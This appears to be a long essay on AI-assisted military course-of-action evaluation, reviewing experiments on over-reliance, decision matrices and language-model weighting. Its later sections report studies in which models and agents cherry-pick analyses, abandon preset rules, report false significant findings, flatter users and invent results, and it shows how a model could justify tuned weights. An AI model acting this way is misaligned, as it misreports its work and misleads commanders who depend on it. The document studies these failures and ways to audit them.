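Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Doctors had already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals.

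Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

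When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing cut over-reliance from 64 to 48 percent, but participants still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

Forcing did not noticeably improve accuracy over all the questions, which suggests that it lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 percent to 67 percent. This is a rough calculation from adjusted averages, and the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, participants rejected a little more good advice while catching more of the bad.

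Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to perform worst with the designs they trusted and liked most. A staff therefore shouldn't judge a new planning procedure by how much its officers like it. Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people who dislike effortful thought. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. That condition is hard to meet for a battle plan, because an officer can quickly check a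 fuel total against a table but cannot quickly check a prediction of how the battle will end.

The closest experiment to reviewing an AI-proposed course of action involved office documents. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used an AI for writing tasks such as analysing product reviews. The AI produced a plan of the steps it would take, along with a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

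Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both exercises did not help further and may have done harm. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

This result may not count against wargames, which also explore "what if" questions, because the participants only imagined a change to the plan and did not play it out. The more useful lesson for a staff is to list the assumptions in an AI draft, such as an open bridge or an enemy who stays put, before considering how well the steps fit together. The officer playing the enemy could also use the list to decide where to attack.

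Asking experts to answer before they see the AI's advice can also make them too reluctant to change their minds. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to use its advice, even though it was more accurate than they were. An officer who sketches a plan before reading the AI draft may likewise anchor on the sketch.

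One alternative is to have the AI comment on the officer's reasoning. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared an AI that made direct suggestions with one that gave feedback on people's reasoning and built on it. The feedback generally led to better outcomes and more reflection. Direct suggestions took less effort to use and seemed to give people ideas for new directions, which a staff needs when looking for a second or third plan.

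### Evidence for and against every option

The computer scientist Tim Miller thinks offering a single recommendation is the problem, because people fixate on it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which need not recommend anything. The software may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The user then picks an option to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin lesion, for which the software would present several plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. The paper warns that this approach takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

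Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 online participants, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The software calculated how strongly each of six features, such as age and location, supported each price. For a feature x and a price range h, this "weight of evidence" is

log [P(x given h) / P(x given any other price range)]

A positive number is evidence for h, and a negative number is evidence against it. The numbers for all six features are added to give a total for each price range. Le and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies each number by how important the feature is to the person. This version uses the same arithmetic as a decision matrix, with price ranges in place of plans and features in place of criteria.

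The AI was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw its recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without being told which price it supported, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices but no recommendation.

| What participants saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with its evidence | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
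| Evidence for one unnamed price | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

Seeing evidence for every price reduced over-reliance by 21 points, raised under-reliance by 7 and took no more time. It also gave the best Brier score, 0.27 against 0.29 with a recommendation. The Brier score measures error and penalises confident mistakes, with zero being perfect. Of the results in these experiments, these best support the idea behind a decision matrix.

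The benefit of showing evidence depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment it was right half the time, and the formula above gives a total error rate of 46 percent with a recommendation and 39 percent with evidence for every price. If the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance stayed the same with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, the total error rate would be 23 percent with a recommendation and 27 percent with evidence. The two displays have equal error rates when the AI is right about 76 percent of the time, but this is only a rough guide because the reliance rates would probably change with a better AI. For battle plans, p is the share of problems on which the AI-proposed COA is the best one available, whereas the Nellis figures measure only whether a COA is viable.

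Seeing all the evidence did not help when the evidence was misleading. Every feature of one house supported a medium price, but the right answer was high. In a smaller follow-up, all the participants who saw the evidence for every price chose medium. A staff that takes its scores from the AI could be misled in the same way, and comparing every plan on every criterion won't reveal the problem.

A second trial found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Participants knew 20 facts about each stranger, such as their age and whether they had a degree, and were paid more for better estimates.

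| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, shown at once | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The group that had to request the evidence, as Miller proposes, had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Participants took 26 to 39 percent longer when they saw evidence than when they saw only a recommendation, and these differences in time were significant.

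In Kornowicz's trial, only 63 percent of the people who could request evidence looked at both sides every time, whereas Le and colleagues' participants needed the evidence to get any help from the AI. A matrix that a staff must complete is more like Le and colleagues' arrangement. Kornowicz's task had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and participants had no neglected third option to discover. Kornowicz did not measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, so opposite changes in the two could have cancelled out.

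When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the strangers, compared with 1.6 among those who requested evidence. The display may have replaced some of their own thinking about the facts. If software fills in a decision matrix and officers only read it, they may think about fewer of the plan's qualities than if they filled it in themselves.

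### Soldiers, cadets and strike planners

Most experiments on military decisions concern identifying or attacking targets. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for over-reliance on software and "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject its advice in favour of one's own judgment.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to its advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent of those with a moderate background and 16 percent of those with the most. The advice was right or wrong at random, so switching was not always a mistake. The results suggest that officers who have used AI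 a little may be easier to sway than those who have never used it or know it well.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier questions where the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. Many staffs will not know their tool's test record, but the result is encouraging for those that do.

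Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably overstates aversion, because it counts anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. The number of trials roughly matches the total for all easier questions with AI advice, so many of the "rejections" were probably by people who had already given the right answer. This would have happened often, since the cadets got 77 percent of their practice questions right. *Adjust for Trust* avoids the problem by counting only initial disagreements.

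*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of aversion. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias many people fear, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's advice reduced the aversion.

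However, these experiments concerned strikes, where rejecting the advice may mean that nobody attacks. A staff that rejects an AI-proposed COA still has to fight with another plan, so caution does not automatically favour rejection.

Time pressure may instead lead people to rely more on software. In *Effects of Time Pressure* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), participants had five minutes to assign missiles to missions, either by hand or with software whose solutions always met the basic requirements but were usually not the best possible. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. The odds that a participant would use the software doubled, but performance did not change significantly.

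The study analysed only 16 people, mostly MIT students, and never gave them wrong advice, but it does resemble a situation in which an AI drafts a viable but second-rate plan. Some participants refused to use software that they knew was imperfect. One experienced Air Force officer accepted its solution as "good enough". The best result under pressure came from a participant who ran the software and then improved its answer by changing one pair of assignments. Boussemart and colleagues gave participants a single automated solution, so the experiment can't show whether comparing several would have helped more than repairing one.

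Published work on officers and AI-drafted COAs consists mostly of demonstrations and advice. The Nellis results compare plans produced by people and software, but do not show whether officers could recognise a bad AI draft. The Modern War Institute at West Point published an account of a training rotation in which the staff used AI as a "staff coach" but deliberately kept it out of COA development. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) recommends compulsory pauses for reflection in officers' planning exercises to reduce automation bias. These pauses are a form of cognitive forcing, and the mixed results above are a reason to test them before making them compulsory.

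### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which people fill in a weighted decision matrix that includes an AI-proposed plan. Le and colleagues came closest, but their participants did not choose the criteria, enter the scores or set any weights, which are the steps where a preference for one plan can influence the result.

A direct test would vary three things:

- whether teams use a matrix or discuss the plans freely
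- whether they know which plan an AI drafted
- whether they fix their criteria and weights before or after reading that draft

Combining these gives eight groups. Teams without a matrix would still write down their criteria, either before or after reading the draft, so that the effect of the matrix can be separated from the effect of when the criteria are written. They would also get as much time as the other teams, because any apparent benefit of the matrix could otherwise come from extra time to think.

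Each team would choose among three plans and receive the same kind of wargame record for each. The AI draft would have two versions with the same sketch, length and prose. In one version, the wargame shows that a bridge can carry the tanks, and the AI plan is the best of the three. In the other, the bridge can't carry them, so they must take a longer route, and the AI plan still works but is clearly worse than a rival. Experts who don't know the source of any plan would confirm both rankings beforehand. Researchers would also have to rewrite the rival plans in the AI draft's format, because officers might otherwise recognise the AI's style without a label.

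This design tests for a genuine comparison directly, because only the evidence changes. The researchers would look at how much the choice changes with it. These invented results show why they need both versions:

| Procedure | Teams choosing the AI plan when it is best | Teams choosing it when it is inferior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Matrix, if it only makes teams suspicious | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
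| Matrix, if it improves the comparison | 88% | 35% | 53 points |

Researchers who used only inferior drafts would count both matrices as successes. Using both versions of the draft lets them see that the suspicious teams respond to the evidence no better than teams without a matrix.

The share of inferior drafts also matters if teams work through several problems. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If half the drafts are bad, officers will soon learn to look for faults. One bad draft after a run of good ones would be a harder test, and probably closer to what a staff with a good tool will face.

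The researchers should ask each officer privately to name a favourite plan before scoring begins, then record every change to a weight or score and whether the team could see the totals at the time. These records would provide direct evidence of any weight tuning, which the river experiment and the accounts of staff practice lack. If other officers scored the same plans without knowing the teams' favourites, comparing the two sets of scores would show whether the teams had inflated any of theirs.

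Such a study would have to be large. Suppose a matrix reduced over-reliance as much as cognitive forcing did in the meal experiment, from 64 to 48 percent. Researchers would need about 150 independent decisions on inferior drafts with a matrix and 150 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. If officers worked in pairs and each pair judged one inferior draft, the study would need 600 officers. Lussier's experiments used more than 600 captains, so a staff college could do it over several courses.

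Testing whether a matrix works better when the criteria are set first would take about four times as many teams for an effect of the same size. If the matrix helped only when the criteria were set first, that would be good evidence for the Army's early deadline for setting them. If it helped equally either way, the benefit would more likely come from making teams examine every plan on every criterion.

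A later version could also vary who writes the criteria. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a set of AI agents in which one, acting as executive officer, drafted the mission statement and proposed the criteria for evaluating courses of action. If the same model then drafts a plan, it may favour the same qualities in both, in which case fixing the criteria early would protect much less against bias toward that plan. To test this, some teams could receive criteria from the model that drafted the plan and others criteria from officers who had not seen the plan.

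## Tests of language models that set weights and write justifications

A language model can suggest criteria for a comparison, weight them, score the plans and write the recommendation. Researchers have built systems for each of these tasks and tested some of them, mostly on civilian problems. A model may make poor judgments, and even one capable of good judgments may give an officer the result the officer asked for.

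### From criteria to a written recommendation

Several of these systems get their weights from Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). The model compares the criteria two at a time and rates how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. For example, if it rates speed twice as important as protection, protection twice as important as sustainment, and speed four times as important as sustainment, the weights are 57, 29 and 14 percent. A consistency check detects contradictory ratings, such as putting sustainment above speed after putting speed above protection and protection above sustainment.

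Passing the consistency check doesn't make the weights right. In the earlier example of three plans scored on speed, protection and sustainment, these weights give A, the AI-proposed plan, a score of 64, against 56 for B and 49 for C, and the answers behind the weights are perfectly consistent. AHP also derives weights from judgments of importance that don't account for how far the plans differ, which is the mistake Parnell and Trainor warned against.

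*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on LEGAL-AHP, a set of expert-annotated problems, and reports that structured AHP procedures brought the models closer to the experts' judgments. That is reassuring for questions that call for expertise, but how many casualties to accept to save an hour is the commander's decision, and agreement with a panel of experts can't settle it.

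Models' comparisons are also uncertain. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) turns each rating into a range, so that the uncertainty carries through to the weights. The method first repairs inconsistent ratings. A staff that used it should keep the original ratings, because the repair changes the model's judgments.

*Doc2AHP* (2026) describes a system in which several "expert" agents read the documents and compare the criteria separately. A "leader" agent then gives guidance such as "Safety should be significantly more important than Cost", which the software turns into a limit on the weights. A commander is entitled to impose such a limit. In the earlier example, though, ranking speed above protection and protection above sustainment was enough to put A ahead in about 95 percent of the remaining weight sets. One sentence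 from a leader agent could therefore determine which plan wins, even though the final weights would look like a panel's consensus.

In *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (2025), a model scores every option from 1 to 9 on every criterion, and software adds the weighted scores. The model then receives the totals and describes each option's strengths and weaknesses. Because its input already shows which option won, these descriptions are not independent support for the result. A staff could instead ask the model for the strengths and weaknesses before the scores.

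Park and colleagues want their proposed military system to show in which phase of the wargame a plan gained or lost its advantage. An officer can check such a claim against the wargame record more easily than a general statement that a plan is "robust".

### How closely models agree with planners

The most relevant military test covers mission analysis, the step in which the Army wants a staff to settle its criteria. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve staff documents, and asked for a mission analysis brief. Planning experts had written 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs.

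The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of these items right. In the main test, models made 58 percent of the required points when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 percent when they had to infer it. About 60 percent of the failures were omissions.

The test did not involve listing evaluation criteria, but omissions would matter there too, because an unlisted criterion has a weight of zero. The experiments on listing objectives showed that people also leave out objectives they care about. Comparing an officer's list with a model's could be useful if the two tend to omit different things, but nobody appears to have tested this on a staff.

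The researchers used another model, GPT-5.6, to grade the briefs. On 190 items that four planners had also graded, its agreement with the planners' majority verdict was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The planners' average agreement with one another was 0.43. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because a majority verdict is more consistent than any one planner's. But adding the model's grades to the four planners' barely changed the overall agreement, from 0.42 to 0.41.

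Model graders favour long answers and their own writing, and they can also prefer an answer because of its position in a list. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had the grader mark one brief at a time, so the order of the briefs could not matter. They also capped briefs at 3,000 words. The correlation between length and score was 0.70 without the cap and 0.26 with it. Some of that correlation is fair, since a longer brief has room to meet more requirements, but a staff comparing a ten-page AI draft with a two-page rival runs the same risk of rewarding length itself.

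Gemini 3.1 Pro, a second grader from a different developer, marked every brief again as a check on favouritism. The two graders' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.94. GPT-5.6 had also given its highest score to a model from a company other than OpenAI.

These results support having a model score plans one at a time, at equal length, against requirements that experts wrote beforehand, and having a model from a second developer repeat the scoring. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also froze their weights before grading. But their grader answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a brief kept two missions separate. Deciding whether a plan deserves 60 or 70 for protection is harder, and a model that grades briefs well may do it poorly.

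Some models also stopped partway through their briefs. A content filter cut off all of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs about one crisis and four of its five about another. If a filter cut off the assessment of one plan because the plan involved heavier strikes, the comparison would be lopsided for reasons unrelated to the plan's merits.

A scoring scale can also contain hidden weights. *WARBENCH* (2026) automatically scores models' tactical decisions, with up to 3 points each for target selection and resource allocation and up to 2 each for timing and force preservation. A staff that borrowed this scale would make the survival of its own troops worth a fifth of the total score without having discussed any weights.

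### What becomes cheap

Ordinary software could already find weights that make a chosen plan win. A language model can also write a plausible military reason for each change to the weights, and it can reword, split or merge criteria as easily as it changes numbers. The table shows three small changes to the earlier example, each with the kind of reason a model could write in seconds.

| Change | Stated reason | A (AI-proposed) | B | C |
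|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: equal weights | | 56.7 | 55.0 | **58.3** |
| Weights of 36, 33 and 31 percent for speed, protection and sustainment | The enemy's reserve could arrive within hours | **57.5** | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Merge protection and sustainment into "endurance", then weight the two criteria equally | Both describe how long the force can hold out | **62.5** | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Redefine sustainment, which cuts C's score from 85 to 79 | Only supplies that move with the force should count | **56.7** | 55.0 | 56.3 |

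Each reason could be true, and an officer might make any of these changes in good faith. Merging the criteria is the easiest change to overlook because the remaining criteria still have equal weights. But speed now counts for half the total, as it would if the staff had listed it twice.

A reviewer who asks whether each change is sensible will probably accept all three. The reviewer would learn more by asking the model to justify the opposite change. It can argue just as smoothly that a fast advance will outrun its supplies, so sustainment needs more weight. If both arguments are equally convincing, neither explains why the staff changed the weights in favour of its preferred plan.

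An officer could make A win without altering any weights by asking a model for several sets, each with reasons, and submitting one that favors A with its original justification. A ranks first under about a third of all possible weight sets. If the model's answers were spread evenly over the possibilities, five requests would have a better than 85 percent chance of producing at least one set that made A win. A real model's answers would cluster more than this, but the officer could also vary the wording of the request. Only a record of all the requests would reveal the selection.

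### Asking a model for a particular result

No one seems to have published a test in which a model is asked to make a chosen course of action win a decision matrix. The closest evidence comes from studies of statistical analysis by coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs. A statistician has to choose which data to include, how to measure things and which formula to fit. Different defensible choices can give different answers, much as different criteria and weights can in a decision matrix.

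In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents used survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent did the task 20 times under each of three instructions.

| Instruction | Claude Code: runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex: runs supporting the hypothesis |
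|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Act as a researcher who believes the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the results that fit the hypothesis best | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The third instruction told Claude Code to explore "analytically defensible" approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". This reversed most of the agent's conclusions but hardly changed the estimates behind them. The main change was that the agent dropped the rules that would have constrained it. It quoted a rule it had set beforehand, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and statistically significant, in 10 of its 20 conclusions under the neutral instruction but in only 2 under the third.

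The same thing could happen in a staff's matrix without any change to the scores. If the staff's rule was to choose the plan with the highest total, a model could score the plans fairly, with C in the lead, and then recommend A because the totals are "close" and A offers "greater initiative". Checking the arithmetic wouldn't catch this, so a reviewer would have to compare the recommendation with the staff's rule.

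Newer agents have similar problems. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A result counts as statistically significant if data with no real effect would produce one at least that strong no more than 5 percent of the time. The agents reported significant results at rates from 54 percent, for Claude Opus 5.5, to 98 percent. The rate for GPT-6.1-Sol was 88 percent.

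That request didn't favour any particular conclusion, so it is more like asking for a strong recommendation than asking for plan A to win. The agents' assurances were also unreliable. In another test, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as when it was not.

A language model's answer can shift when the user says which result they want. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave fourteen models invented data on hospital prices before and after a merger. The neutral prompt asked the model to determine whether prices rose. The other prompts began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt were often the ones whose answers moved furthest when the user wanted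 to show no effect. Developers have since replaced the test's leading models, so the ranking is out of date, but a staff should not assume that a more capable tool is harder to sway.

Other work found smaller effects. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) summarises two earlier studies, including one by Asher, Hall and co-authors, on whether agents search for a desired statistical result. Explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, but standard or mildly slanted requests produced only modest shifts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had agents write two research papers without pushing them towards a result. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative findings. Seven of eleven people asked had expected the agents to cherry-pick or otherwise massage the results.

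How an agent behaves therefore depends heavily on the model and the wording. The instruction that reversed Claude Code's conclusions had little effect on Codex. Refusals also vary. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of requests for help with research fraud, ranked from naive curiosity to open malice. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request made in a single message, but it refused less consistently in longer exchanges. A request to rebalance three criteria in light of the enemy's reserve doesn't look like fraud, so a model is less likely to refuse it.

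### Values, facts and agreeable models

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, is common outside statistics too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found it in all eleven models they tested (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). According to a summary of that research, *Stanford/CMU quantitative findings on LLM sycophancy* (2026), the models endorsed users' positions 49 percent more often than people did when giving general advice. Sycophancy occurs even in mathematics. In *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, GPT-5.2 behaved sycophantically on 36 percent of problems that the researchers had deliberately made self-contradictory.

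*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate sycophantic shifts toward a user's view from rational ones, in which a model changes its answer because the user has supplied real information. In a decision matrix, the difference depends on which entry the model changes. If a commander says an hour is worth eight casualties, the model should change the weights, because the commander has authority over that trade-off. If the commander forecasts that plan A will hold the line for five hours, the model should not raise A's score without evidence. If the commander says only "I like plan A", the model should change neither the weights nor the scores.

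The statistical experiments are better evidence about scores than about weights. Allen and Peterson's data had a correct answer, so any movement towards the user's wish was an error, but no dataset contains the correct weight for a criterion such as speed. When a model changes the weights to suit a commander's remark about a plan, it may be wrongly treating the remark as a statement of values, or it may be correctly inferring what the commander cares about. To distinguish the two, a test would have to state the commander's values and favourite plan separately and include cases where they conflict.

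Leading a model towards an answer can improve accuracy when the answer is right. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce published results and recognise those that could not be reproduced. According to a blog post on the research, *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a prompt encouraging confirmation raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible tasks from 62 to 74 percent but cut its detection of impossible tasks from 90 to 60 percent. Agents also made up outputs for tasks they had earlier correctly called impossible.

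On these figures, the slanted prompt gives more right answers overall when more than about 71 percent of the tasks are reproducible. The same could happen at a headquarters whose drafting tool is generally good. Asking a second model to confirm that the AI-proposed plan is best would usually work well, but it would fail when another plan was better, which is when the check is most needed.

### Tuning that nobody intended

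Miao and colleagues show how a preference can affect an analysis even when no one asks for a particular result. They gave agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, including the one about immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then reported one of the hundred.

The two camps of agents had nearly identical results after the first round. Their results then diverged because each round influenced what the agents tried next, and the gap widened again when the agents chose what to report. On immigration, it reached 72 percent of the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

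The agents also explained away inconvenient results. When two of them found the same small negative effect, the one with anti-immigration beliefs took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the one with pro-immigration beliefs attributed it to differences between countries and added a correction. Both responses are defensible. Another model found no major error in 86 percent of the agents' reports, and a majority of expert human reviewers passed 31 of 40 sampled reports.

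Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents a similar belief on the same question and found almost no change in the estimates. They compared one belief with a neutral prompt and averaged the results of every model an agent ran. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs and looked mainly at the single result each agent reported. These differences may explain part of the disagreement, so the 72 percent may not be typical.

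Much of the gap came from how the agents measured immigration. Analyses that counted immigrants already in a country tended to give negative results, while those that counted new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Agents on each side tended to choose the measure that suited their belief. A military staff faces a similar choice when it defines tempo as either "hours until the enemy reaches the line" or "hours until our force is ready to counterattack". Both definitions are reasonable, but they may favour different plans.

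A model that writes both the plan and the criteria could do this without any stated belief. If it misreads the commander's guidance as a call for speed, it may draft a fast plan and then list tempo and surprise as criteria. The plan would then score well because the criteria contain the same mistake. No experiment on military staffs has measured how often this happens.

A staff can easily test whether the plan influenced a model's choice of criteria by starting a new session without the plan, providing only the higher headquarters' order and the commander's guidance, and asking for criteria. A model may set criteria more fairly than an officer in this respect, because an officer who has read the plan can't forget it on demand. But the new session still shares the original model's tendencies, so a second developer's model or an officer who hasn't read the plan would be a stronger check.

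### Turning the same tools on the matrix

The features that make it easy to tune the weights also make them easy to audit. An agent can log every set of weights it tries, which officers rarely do, and it can repeat a comparison thousands of times. Miao and colleagues used their agents' logs to build the m-value, the probability that a sound analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data for about $100 and found that 13.5 percent of the human teams' reports fell in the most extreme 5 percent of the range.

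The same idea applies to a decision matrix. If a staff weights speed at 80 percent and the other two criteria at 10 percent each, A leads C by 27.5 points. Only about 4 percent of all weight sets give A so large a lead, so a reviewer should ask about the weights. But with the tuned weights of 36, 33 and 31 percent, A leads C by a quarter of a point, and 42 percent of weight sets give it at least that large a lead. The m-value would not flag this tuning because the result looks ordinary, so it is better at detecting exaggerated leads than careful tuning of close comparisons.

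The share of weight sets that favour a plan can also mislead. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a researcher writing as Jessica describes asking Claude Code to reanalyse one of their own studies in many ways. The agent worked quickly but summarised the results by counting how often they were significant. Jessica objects that the variations are not random draws from anything, so the count has no clear meaning. A model that reports the share of weight sets favouring a plan should therefore state which sets it counted.

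Gunsilius and colleagues detect selection by resetting the agent, rerunning it on many subsets of the data, and counting how often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favourable. If it picks that analysis twice as often in those cases as it does overall, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to about the intended 5 percent.

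A matrix with three plans has no subsets to draw, but a staff could change the evidence instead. For example, it could run the model 20 times with a wargame record in which A is fast and 20 times with one in which A is slow. If the model gives speed more than 36 percent of the weight in 15 of the first 20 runs and 5 of the second 20, the weight depends partly on the results. Withholding the wargame results until the model has set the weights is simpler and prevents the problem.

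For replay, Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the person wrote the instructions before seeing any results and didn't change them afterward. In a headquarters, an officer might break this assumption by reading the totals, rephrasing the request and trying again. The officer is then doing part of the selecting, and will still remember the earlier totals after the software is reset. The log therefore has to include the officer's messages as well as the model's answers.

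Models can also score plans without knowing who wrote them. Allen and Peterson removed anything that identified the model or the prompt before GPT-5.2 classified the responses in their study. In a sample of 46, a human assistant agreed with GPT-5.2 about 95 percent of the time on whether a response reported a significant effect, which is a fairly easy fact to extract. Judging whether an analysis had a major error is harder. Miao and colleagues' AI reviewer matched the human majority on that question in only 28 of 40 cases, though the human reviewers also often disagreed with one another. A staff could reasonably let a model extract crossing times and fuel figures from unlabelled plans and keep officers responsible for scores that rest on judgment.

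A model can also argue for the losing plan. Miao and colleagues used agents with opposing beliefs to map the possible analyses, because each group explored choices that an agent without a stated belief might never have tried. A staff could assign one agent to each plan and give them all the same time and information. A well-written case would be weak evidence for a plan, since a model can write one for almost anything. The agents would be more useful for producing claims that an officer can check, such as that the wargame left out a second bridge.

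Agents can also check each other's claims if told to. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports five cases in which helper agents invented or misrepresented results. The supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft.
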